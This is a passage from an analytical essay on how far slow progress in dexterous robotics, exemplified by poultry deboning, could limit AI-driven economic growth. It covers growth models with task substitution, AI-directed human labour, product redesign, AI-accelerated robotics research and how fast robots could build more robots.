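These weights would fall most if the federal poultry project achieved its goal of a robot that matches people on speed and yield through six months in a working plant. If a specialised program did this after more than twenty years of research, it would show that robots can debone poultry, but it would also fit the old pattern of one slow project per cut. The result would mean much more if the robot ran a general model that had learned the cut in a few weeks and could then learn another, such as boning a thigh. Repeat orders would be better evidence than a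 first sale, because some plants ran fixed machines for years before taking them out.

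## How much would slow robotics hold back economic growth?

If robots take decades to learn jobs like deboning, the effect on growth will depend on how much of the economy is physical work, how heavily the rest of the economy relies on that work, and whether people who lose desk jobs take up manual ones.

### When every task is essential

Ramani and Wang's economy of think-pieces and buildings assumed that people want the two products in fixed proportion. Growth economists usually allow some flexibility, with a formula such as

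*Y* = (*a*₁*X*₁ʳ + *a*₂*X*₂ʳ + …)¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *Y* is total output, each *X* is the amount of one task that gets done, and each *a* is that task's importance. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When *σ* is below one, *r* is negative, so a task's term shrinks towards zero as the amount of that task grows without limit. That task no longer holds output back, but the other terms keep output finite, so every task is a weak link. When *σ* is one or more, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to make output unlimited.

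Suppose AI supplies unlimited cognitive work and nothing changes in the remaining tasks, which start with a share *s* of the economy. Output then rises by a factor of (1/*s*)ᵖ, where *p* = *σ*/(1 − *σ*).

Suppose physical tasks make up 40 percent of the economy. If nobody changes job, output rises 2.5 times at *σ* = 0.5 but only 1.26 times at *σ* = 0.2. If all the displaced workers move to physical tasks and are as good at them as the people already there, 2.5 times as many people do physical work, which multiplies both results by another 2.5. The table also shows the yearly growth if the change took ten or thirty years.

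| Case | Final output | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes job, *σ* = 0.5 | 2.5 times | 10% a year | 3.1% a year |
| Nobody changes job, *σ* = 0.2 | 1.26 times | 2% a year | 0.8% a year |
| Everyone moves, *σ* = 0.5 | 6.25 times | 20% a year | 6.3% a year |
| Everyone moves, *σ* = 0.2 | 3.14 times | 12% a year | 3.9% a year |

A bottleneck therefore caps the level of output, but output can grow quickly on the way to that cap. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, and productivity is still growing at about that rate. In three of the four cases, the economy would grow several times faster than that for a decade, even with no progress in robotics. Growth would then slow to the rate at which physical work improves.

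Ten years would be unusually quick for a new technology to spread. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam in the US economy until 1920, according to *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an article in Inference Magazine. Electric lighting and the personal computer each took 30 years to reach half of households. AI for desk work may spread faster because it runs on computers that offices already have. But if it also took 30 years, only the two cases in which everyone moves would clearly stand out from ordinary growth.

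Those two cases are also the least realistic, since few lawyers could quickly become good electricians. But employers would at least be drawing people toward manual work. Liu and Papanikolaou (2025) predict that AI will reverse past trends and favour lower-paid occupations that need less education and employ more men, a description that fits many manual jobs.

New manual workers would need tools, vehicles and buildings too. The illustration ignores this by treating labour as the only input to physical work.

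### Higher pay for manual work

In the illustration, pay for physical work rises to 6.25 times its original level at *σ* = 0.5 and 3.14 times at *σ* = 0.2, whether or not anyone changes jobs. Cognitive work becomes so abundant that it is almost free, so nearly all income goes to people doing physical work, which is still scarce.

Such wages would make mediocre machines much more attractive. At present wages, a breast-deboning machine has to replace 117 to 157 workers to pay for the meat it wastes. If wages rose to 3.14 times their present level and meat prices stayed the same, it would have to replace only 37 to 50. But meat prices would probably rise too, because producing meat takes a lot of physical work. Each wasted pound would then cost the plant more.

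Trammell and Korinek (2023) make the general version of this argument in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. If a robot that can do a worker's job costs a fixed amount of output, nobody builds it while wages are low, but it becomes profitable once wages rise far enough. Full automation can therefore arrive eventually without any breakthrough in robots' abilities, as long as somebody can build a machine that does the work, even at a high price.

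Automation could take a long time even after it becomes technically possible. In *Discussion*, a response to another growth model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. The study estimated that people would remain cheaper than automation for many years, even if the cost of automation halved annually.

### What would automating all remote work be worth?

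In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the same formula to estimate the gain from unlimited cognitive work. They begin with software, which accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at *σ* = 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at 0.3, the value they prefer.

They then consider everything that a remote worker could do with a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. If AI did all of it in unlimited quantities, the gain would depend heavily on *σ*:

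- At *σ* = 0.3, GDP would rise by 18 percent.
- At *σ* = 0.5, it would rise by 50 percent.
- At *σ* = 0.75, it would more than triple.

The first two gains may seem small given unlimited cognitive labour. One reason is that Jones and Tonetti assign only a third of the economy to cognitive labour, while the illustration above assigned 60 percent to cognitive tasks. Another is that they assume displaced workers stay idle.

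A rough extension of their calculation at *σ* = 0.3 shows how much that second assumption matters. If the displaced workers doubled the amount of physical labour but had to share the existing machines and buildings, GDP would rise by about 48 percent instead of 18. If machines and buildings doubled too, it would rise by about 140 percent. Most of the gain from automating remote work might therefore come from former remote workers moving into physical work.

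The case for a low *σ* rests partly on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review whose preferred estimate of this elasticity is 0.3, and two other studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits on *σ*, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital look like a better substitute.

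They also point to computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to owners of computing equipment fell from 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to about 3 percent. The formula predicts this for an abundant task when *σ* is below one.

This is reasonable evidence that *σ* is below one, but much weaker evidence for any particular value. Substituting machines for workers is also different from substituting ideas for physical work. For example, an engineer might redesign a house so that it takes half as many hours of work on site to build, and AI could do a lot of this kind of redesign. The shrimp peelers and paste tomatoes show that manual tasks can be easier to avoid than they look.

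### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, production consists of many tasks, and firms use either people or machines for each one, whichever is cheaper. Automation happens when a firm switches a task from people to machines. At that moment the two cost the same, so a gradual changeover adds nothing to productivity by itself. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines improve faster than people.

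They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Capital received about 35 percent of income on average, so this advantage added nearly 1.3 points a year to productivity growth. That accounts for all of the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital), which was only 1.2 percent a year.

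In the next scenario, firms stop automating new tasks in 1950 but keep improving the machines they have. This would have removed 87 percent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Tasks already automated would have kept getting cheaper, but people would still have limited how much of everything else got done. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent.

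The historical result supports the worry about slow robotics, because it suggests that growth depends on extending machines to new tasks and not just on making them better at old ones. However, AI that takes over desk work would also extend machines to a huge range of new tasks, and the result does not show that growth must be slow if the new tasks are all cognitive.

The 87 percent figure also depends on an unusual measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. Its answers imply that the automated share of tasks in private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

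If automation was actually half as fast, the machines' estimated advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. The loss also depends on the choice of *σ*. It is 57 percent at *σ* = 0.1 and 134 percent at *σ* = 0.5, and the higher figure would mean that productivity fell after 1950.

The calculation also draws on Moravec's paradox. Jones and Tonetti assume that the next tasks firms automate take at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks still left to people. They justify this by arguing that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines. If Narayanan is right that nobody has properly tested the paradox, this assumption needs testing too.

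### Two simulations of the future

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and research improves the machines, which makes more automation worthwhile.

In the slow simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth.

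In the fast simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Economic growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, a sign that the equations no longer describe a real economy but also that growth by then is explosive.

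Jones and Tonetti run each simulation under three assumptions about whether machines can take over the last few tasks. In the first, machines end up doing everything. In the second, about 3 percent of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the third, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The choice of assumption makes no visible difference for 75 years in the slow simulation, but in the fast one, a few permanently human tasks prevent explosive growth.

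The forecasts have changed considerably between versions, as the table shows.

| Result | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' minimum advantage over people across sectors | 5 points a year | 3 points a year |
| Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | Essentially all | 87% |
| Extra income by 2060 if history continues | 19% | 13% |

Jones and Tonetti warned in their January draft that the numbers would change, mainly because of the ChatGPT estimates. Jones revised them again in his slides for a May 2026 talk. In the slides, the corresponding figure for extra income is 15 percent, and growth in the fast simulation reaches 13 percent by 2040 instead of just under 10.

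The slow simulation comes close to explosive growth, which matters more than any of these changes. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback loop in a number. Growth explodes if the number is above one and settles at a steady rate if it is below. In the March version, the number is 0.95 for the slow simulation and 2.06 for the fast one. In the January version, it was above one even in the main simulation.

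At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, though only after a very long transition. At 0.90, the same formula gives 9 percent. Because small errors change the long-run growth rate so much, it is a poor guide to the distant future. The slow start is a more reliable result, since all the versions produce it when machines improve at their historical pace.

The slow simulation holds back both cognitive and physical machines, and the fast one speeds up both, so neither shows what would happen if AI advanced quickly and robotics slowly. Jones and Tonetti expect reality to mix the two. With fast AI and slow robots, growth might rise quickly as AI took over desk work, then slow as the remaining tasks became scarce, as in the 40 percent illustration.

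### Would people always be needed?

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that slow robotics would not hold back economic growth. He starts from the premises that a finite amount of computing can reproduce any kind of work and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. It might include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and academic economics, can stay fixed without stopping growth or becoming extremely valuable.

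The main result is that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If only people did some of it, that work would fall further behind everything else because the number of people is limited, and an extra hour of it would become increasingly valuable. Eventually it would be worth automating, however much computing power that took.

From then on, the economy grows at the same rate as computing. People can still earn wages, which Restrepo expects to be higher on average than before. But a wage can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, so labour's share of income falls towards zero as the economy grows.

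This model is of little use for estimating how long slow robotics would hold back growth. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machinery physical work needs, and he treats energy and computing as a single resource. The equations don't separately account for grippers wearing out or a shortage of robot arms. Thompson and colleagues argue that if computing grows slowly, the transition could matter more than the final state. They note that yearly improvement in processors' performance for the price fell from 48 percent around the turn of the century to 8 percent in 2008–2013, although better algorithms have made up for some of this slowdown.

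Marc Bara's 2025 extension allows for some essential physical tasks that no amount of computing can automate. Bara shows that labour then keeps a positive share of income permanently. If a task is possible but very expensive to automate, machines eventually take it over unless computing stops growing first, so it does not guarantee labour a lasting share.

Bara's result about wages does not imply slow growth. With physical work receiving a share *β* of income, and a fixed number of workers who do not become more productive, the growth rate of output is

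*g*ʏ = (1 − *β*)*g*ǫ

where *g*ǫ is the growth rate of computing. In Bara's numerical example, *β* is one half and computing grows at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. If machines could never do the physical task, workers would keep half of all income, and the economy would still grow at 10 percent a year.

This is because Bara sets *σ* equal to one, which lets unlimited cognitive work raise output without limit even though somebody still has to do the physical work. If *σ* were below one, labour's share would rise towards 100 percent, and growth would fall to the rate at which physical labour improves. Growth could therefore be 10 percent or almost zero with the same permanently manual task, depending on *σ*.

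Trammell and Korinek describe another way growth could speed up before all manual work is automated. Machines might be able to build more machines before they can produce everything consumers want. The stock of machines could then grow very fast while people still debone chicken and care for the elderly. Consumption would share in that growth if *σ* were one, but labour would still hold consumption back if *σ* were lower. In this scenario, investment could boom long before most people's living standards rose as quickly.

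### Objections to the slow forecasts

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) argues that growth models like Jones and Tonetti's contain little that is specific to AI, and he suggests several changes. The change most relevant to robotics concerns the direction of research. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, a new idea improves machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but in a real economy people seeking profit would concentrate on the bottlenecks.

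Food processing offers a partial reply to Coey's objection, since decades of demand from meat plants did not produce a good deboning machine. But the budgets were small, and the researchers were human. If manual wages tripled and millions of capable AI researchers had little else of value to do, far more effort would go into robotics than the meat industry has ever funded. Machines would still need to be tested on real carcasses, but many more tests could run at once. Coey's objection therefore seems right in direction, and Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation probably understates how quickly the last tasks would be automated.

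Coey also suggests treating AI as a growing population of digital workers, which would relieve the shortage of human labour. But digital workers would help only with the tasks they can do. The 40 percent illustration already assumes an unlimited supply of them, and physical work still limits output.

A third, more useful suggestion is that AI might make a person better at a task that still needs hands, a possibility Jones and Tonetti leave out by assuming that either a person or a machine does each task. For example, an electrician who gets instant help from AI with a strange wiring fault finishes sooner. If AI doubled the productivity of everyone doing physical work, it would double every final output in the illustration.

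Coey adds that AI may make research more productive, and that the simulations do not let AI improve AI separately from other technology. Both effects would speed up the feedback loop, but neither is easy to measure. Coey accepts that such extensions are much easier to propose than to model. The fast simulation in the March version partly addresses these objections by letting the whole economy improve as fast as computers do.

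Another objection is that robots may improve sooner than the slow simulation assumes. In that simulation, firms start by automating less than 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and at that rate it takes about 40 years to halve them. If general-purpose robots arrived around 2030, they could take over many of those tasks within a few years of large-scale production. The past pattern of using a different machine for each job would no longer be a guide, and the value of *σ* would matter much less because human labour would no longer be the scarce input.

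Growth would then run into other limits, such as energy and materials. Trammell and Korinek estimate that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income. They calculate that with a fixed resource at that share, full automation could still raise long-run growth more than tenfold. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between the resource and all other inputs.

This objection depends almost entirely on the date. The best robots of 2026 reach 99 percent reliability mainly on tasks that tolerate small errors, so 2030 looks too early for jobs like deboning. It is less obviously too early for sorting, packing and carrying, which employ far more people. Jones's own example of a slow weak link is the self-driving car, which has taken more than 20 years since DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its robot car race in 2005.

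### How much does food processing matter?

Food and drink manufacturing accounts for roughly 1 percent of US output. If machines did all of this work and could do an unlimited amount of it, GDP would rise by only about 0.4 percent at *σ* = 0.3. The gain from automating poultry plants alone would be too small to notice in national statistics.

Even if such a small sector were a bottleneck, the economy could still grow a great deal. The next table uses the formula with *σ* = 0.3 to show how far output could rise if machines did everything except a group of hard-to-automate manual tasks.

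| Stubborn tasks' share of the economy | Nobody changes job | Everyone moves to the stubborn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 20% | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| 40% | 1.5 times | 3.7 times |

The largest figures show that a sector the size of food processing could not by itself stop AI from transforming the economy. They are not forecasts, since nobody expects the whole workforce to end up in poultry processing.

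The 1 percent row probably overstates how much food processing would limit growth. Restrepo is right that an economy has to feed people, but if hand-cut meat such as boneless chicken breast became very expensive, shoppers could buy whole birds, minced meat or beans instead. Thompson and colleagues describe an economy in which all tasks can be replaced in this way, at least imperfectly. Output in such an economy can keep growing even if machines do only some of the work.

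A small sector can still matter if its tasks resemble many others in the economy. Surgery and some building repairs, for example, share some of the features that make deboning difficult, such as a target hidden from view. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

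Nobody appears to have measured what share of physical work leaves as little room for error as deboning. If half of the physical work in the 40 percent illustration did, the 20 percent row would apply. Output could then double before those tasks kept it from rising further, even if no displaced worker took up manual work.

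## Can AI get physical work done without dexterous robots?

In the growth calculations above, manual work mostly stays as it is today until robots or extra workers take it on. But AI could direct the people who do this work, redesign products and factories so that less of the work needs dexterity, or speed up robotics research. Once robots can make more robots, their numbers might also grow much faster than they do now.

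### AI-directed human labour

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to speed up physical production before robots can do most of the work. Workers would wear phones or other sensors so that AI could watch them and give specific advice as they worked. AI would also use the recordings to improve a whole factory's methods, and coordinate big projects by tracking everyone involved. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that these changes, which don't require better robots, could raise physical output about tenfold.

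| Source of the gain | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Former desk workers take manual jobs |

The three factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten.

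**Better workers.** The twofold gain assumes that AI can make an average worker about as good as the best. In one cited study of mostly manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times the average, and in another, 1.9 times. If output follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is that good.

Some food jobs have gaps this large. J.M. Clayton's best crab pickers produced 50 pounds a day, nearly three times the company's minimum. But much of a good picker's speed comes from practice, so AI could tell a slow picker where to cut without making them cut any faster.

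A chicken deboner has less room to improve. The conveyor sets the pace, and at 40 birds a minute about 19,000 birds go past each worker in an eight-hour shift. A faster line would mean more repetitive cutting in a cold room, which already puts workers' hands and wrists at risk. More careful cutting wouldn't add much either. If people leave 13 percent of the meat on the carcass, as Subbiah estimates, recovering all of it would increase the meat from each bird by only 15 percent.

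Coaching would probably help beginners most, and plants have many because deboners leave so quickly. For deboning, a gain of 10 to 30 percent seems more realistic than a doubling. Electricians and mechanics could gain more, since they spend much of their time diagnosing problems.

**Better firms.** Davidson and Hadshar calculate that moving a firm up two standard deviations would multiply its productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. They chose two deviations instead of three because AI can't quickly improve a firm's equipment without advanced robots. Some of the difference between firms probably still comes from equipment, and some comes from better workers, which is already counted in the estimate. Poultry plants may have few easy gains left, because they already track yield closely and their output per worker barely rose between 2006 and 2022.

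If AI takes over most desk work, it is reasonable to guess that the manual workforce could double. The new deboners would need more cone lines or extra shifts on the existing ones.

At the low ends of the ranges, 1.5 for workers and 1.7 for firms, output per worker would rise about 2.5-fold. With twice as many workers, total output would rise fivefold. Even the 2.5-fold gain, if it took a decade, would mean growth of about 10 percent a year, compared with 26 percent for the tenfold gain. So AI-directed labour could transform growth for a while even if Davidson and Hadshar are far too optimistic about the size of the effect. Growth would then slow, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

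Employers could quickly start using AI to direct workers who accept it, but many people would dislike having a camera record their every movement. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that raising productivity this way might reduce workers' freedom.

### Redesigning the work

A dishwasher sprays plates with hot water instead of scrubbing each one, so only loading and unloading the racks still take dexterity. AI might find ways to reduce the need for dexterity in many other jobs, as engineers have in processing some foods.

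The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Toward deep automation* against picturing the future of manufacturing as humanoids in today's factories. Simpler machines already make most of the movements in a factory, and people do the remaining jobs. Humanoids would be a costly, clumsy and slow way to fill those jobs. According to Drexler, one robot hand, the Shadow Hand, cost €110,000 in 2022.

Drexler imagines two factories for a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. In one, 1,000 general-purpose robots each make whole products, while in the other, each product passes along a chain of 1,000 devices that each perform one motion. If the robots and devices work at the same speed, the factories produce the same amount. But if each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much per dollar spent on machines.

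These figures are illustrative, but they show why high-volume factories use specialised machines. But somebody has to design all those machines. Drexler expects AI to take over much of that work, after which computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers could make the parts with little labour. An addendum from March 2025 cites a BBC report on a Chinese company whose chess-playing robot needed an arm to move the pieces. The arm would have pushed the price to about $40,000, but the company's Mr Tang claims that using AI in the engineering cut the cost to $1,000.

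Drexler's argument applies to motions that a factory repeats millions of times, in surroundings that engineers can design along with the machines. A breast-deboning machine is already a chain of simple devices, and it wastes meat because engineers can't design the chicken to suit it. They have much more freedom to design a robot or a solar panel to suit the machines that make it.

Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* describes how some companies stiffen fabric, which is limp and hard to predict, with chemicals so that a robot can handle it like sheet metal. But people still assemble nearly all of the wire harnesses that carry power and signals around a car. Carmakers design this wiring themselves and have far more money than poultry plants, so even a company that is free to redesign its product may not be able to remove the handwork.

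Redesign can also take a long time. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they kept their old layouts and gained little. The large gains came after engineers rearranged the machines around the flow of production. Policy Gradients expects humanoids to be useful in the meantime, because they can work in buildings designed for people.

Old houses and human bodies are harder to redesign than factories, so plumbers and surgeons will still have to deal with whatever they find. The possibility of redesign is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that manufacturing will remain a weak link than to doubt that repair or surgery will.

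### What can computation speed up?

AI could also make robots dexterous sooner by speeding up robotics research, which involves reasoning and simulation as well as slow or expensive experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, and less in fields that need such experiments.

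The gains are clearest in software. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees with no robotics expertise to program a robot dog, and let one team use Claude. On the four tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, later did the same tasks by itself in under ten minutes. The model available during the original experiment had got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

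But Claude couldn't make the robot dog fetch a beach ball. It moved the dog behind the ball but couldn't control the ball well enough to push it back. People steering the dog manually managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball go off course and correct the next push. Ilie and colleagues also point out that none of the tasks required Claude to develop low-level control of the dog's motors.

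Early attempts to have language models program robot arms relied heavily on human preparation. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models in March and found that they did worse as the ready-made functions people supplied for seeing and moving became more basic. By September, *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) described coding agents that write, check and revise such functions themselves, so people may soon have to do less of this preparation.

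Direct steering is also improving, but it is very slow. The robotics company Galbot tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Working with a robot foundation model, Astra succeeded in five of ten trials that required dexterous hands. When it controlled the fingers directly, it struggled to coordinate their contact with the object. In a walking test, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total, and the simulation had to pause during each call.

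### How much does practice in a simulator help?

The largest test of this kind, *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November and gave coding agents 456 difficult tasks with simulated robots. The agents could steer the robot step by step, write a program to control it, or train a new control model. GPT-6 Astra did best. For 391 of the tasks, the team could compare how it did under realistic conditions, when it had only the robot's own sensors and usually one attempt, and how it did with full access to the simulator. A further experiment added some of that access one piece at a time.

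| What GPT-6 Astra could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The robot's sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited restarts | 53% |
| Sensors, exact state and unlimited restarts | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

Restarts, which let the agent save its progress just before a hard step and retry that step until it worked, helped more than perfect information. Performance fell most on precise steps under realistic conditions. Across all eight agents, the failure rate for assembling objects rose from 34 percent with full access to 80 percent without it. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 held a fan's front guard more than 36 degrees out of line, but the guard would fit only if it was within 5 degrees.

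Steps that change a material, such as wiping, had the highest failure rate of any category, at 66 percent of the steps agents reached. Wang and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect the particular robots and tests used.

These results are much better than one would have expected from Anthropic's kitchen tests in July, where language models that steered an arm directly almost always failed. The two sets of tests differ too much to measure the improvement, but AI can evidently now work out how to do many manipulation tasks if it can retry them in a simulator. The remaining problem is making those solutions work on a real robot.

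Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* that a program can reset a simulated scene and run many copies at once, but a person or machine has to reset a real one physically. AI could write better simulators, but it can't work out the stiffness of every carcass from first principles.

### Experiments on real robots

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents run experiments on real robot arms. People first helped the agents build a system that could reset the scene and recognise success. Without human help, the agents then read research papers, changed the training code, tested the result on the robot and studied its failures. They reached 99 percent success on tasks such as putting pins into holes and cutting a zip tie.

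That figure allows the robot up to eight retries in each trial. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44 percent of tries would reach 99 percent within eight. Xiao and colleagues count retries because a useful robot should recover from mistakes. But a deboning robot can't retry a bad cut.

In the same study, three coding agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in a simulator. Two of them failed on the real robot because friction and contact varied from one attempt to the next.

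Adding robots reduced the time needed, but not in proportion to their number. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, and for the pins from more than 90 minutes to about 40. With more robots, the agents spent more of their time reading each other's results, and their computing use grew faster than the time fell.

Chicken deboning would be harder to set up, but a shortage of trials needn't delay it for decades. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 cuts, a plant would need about 30,000 cuts in a row without a failure, which would take about 14 hours at 35 birds a minute. The plant would also need a system to load each bird and check it for bone and wasted meat, which AI could help build.

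Wear testing is harder to speed up. Finding out whether a gripper survives six months of washing takes about six months, unless engineers can find a harsher test that gives the same answer sooner. AI can shorten the design stage, however. For example, *Task2Hand* (2026) describes a coding agent that designed a robot hand from a user's description, checked candidates in simulation and revised the ones that failed. People made a limited number of decisions along the way, and the work led to a physical prototype, though a prototype still needs testing to show how long it will last.

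AI-driven research therefore seems likely to speed up progress in robot control a great deal, and progress in hardware less. Where existing arms need only better software, the remaining delay could be a few years.

### Robots building robots

The latest doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Epoch AI estimates that annual production of robot arms doubles only about every eight years. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and many buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

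An industrial explosion would be much faster. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year, given today's physical technology and abundant AI to direct it.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long factories would take to reproduce themselves. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note misprints these figures as billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If they produced only new factories and machines, they would reproduce their own capital in 5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, so they estimate a year or less.

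By one estimate, a humanoid robot could pay for itself in six months to a year. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A humanoid that worked day and night would do three times as much work, and assuming skilled AI control doubled that again, its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At that rate, a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, which raises the estimate to one or two years. That figure is then halved because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is now part of a robot's cost.

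The payback estimate depends on robots matching people at every physical task. Today's robots are usually three to ten times slower than people. Even if a $100,000 robot could do the job, working 20 hours a day at a fifth of human speed would make it equivalent to half a worker, and it would take five years to earn back its cost at the same wage.

Davidson and Hadshar call their methods rough. They estimate that the first doublings would take about a year in the main text, but "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

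They expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper. In other industries, production typically has to double between one and five times before costs halve. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, so costs would halve after about three doublings. If the number of robots doubled once a year for three years, then three times at six-month intervals, then three times at three-month intervals, it would grow about 500-fold in just over five years.

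### What the one-year estimate leaves out

The factory calculation counts only the capital that manufacturers own. Mines, power stations, transport and construction firms would also have to expand to support robot factories. The calculation also leaves out the equipment that wears out each year, the time it takes to build factories, and the output that people consume.

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, adds these in a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses government input-output tables, which record what each US industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if machines did all the work and production methods stayed the same. Each row in the table below adds another cost to those in the rows above it.

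| Cost included | Doubling time with equipment used as it is now | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain and worn-out equipment | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing to replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

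Including the missing inputs lengthens the doubling time, but it is still far shorter than the decades the economy now takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar's simple ratio is therefore a fairly good guide to what full automation would allow.

The existing economy would take several years to reach that pace, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again.

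Epoch AI looks at the parts and factories robot makers would need, assuming that human managers run the expansion. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current output is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Epoch AI thinks that if demand soared at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million.

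### Can machines do all the work?

These doubling times all depend on machines being able to do the physical work. Binder argues that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since remote jobs include tasks that need real-time control and spatial reasoning. Binder also concludes that hardware is not the bottleneck, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with hooks that have no sense of touch.

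The examples are good evidence that simple hands can do more than robots currently do with them, but they don't show that simple hands are fast or reliable enough for every job in a supply chain. In the November test, GPT-6 Astra failed about 70 percent of the tasks under realistic conditions, although AI had become superb at mathematics by then. This suggests that AI may learn manipulation well after most other skills. It doesn't refute Binder, because Astra can't do every remote job either.

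One participant in the online discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs* asks whether today's robots are too clumsy for the key steps in making more robots. If so, it might be more than a decade before people can make even 10,000 good enough robots a year. An introduction to Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, also makes the fair criticism that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is.

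Binder argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks wouldn't matter much at first, because people freed from other work could do them. Production could double a little over four times before running short of workers if one task in 20 still needed people, but only a little over twice if one in five did.

Industrial tasks would matter more than food processing. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction rises from about 5 percent of output to 20 percent, and machinery from 1 percent to 17 percent. Building robots requires installing wiring, and cables are hard to handle for some of the same reasons as meat. If robots remained unable to fit cables or repair machines in cramped spaces, that could slow an industrial explosion a lot, unless engineers found designs that eliminated those tasks.

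### Which routes depend most on better manipulation?

AI-directed human labour depends least on dexterous robots, because people do the manual work. It could raise physical output several times over with the robots available in 2026, but the number of workers and their physical limits would eventually stop the growth.

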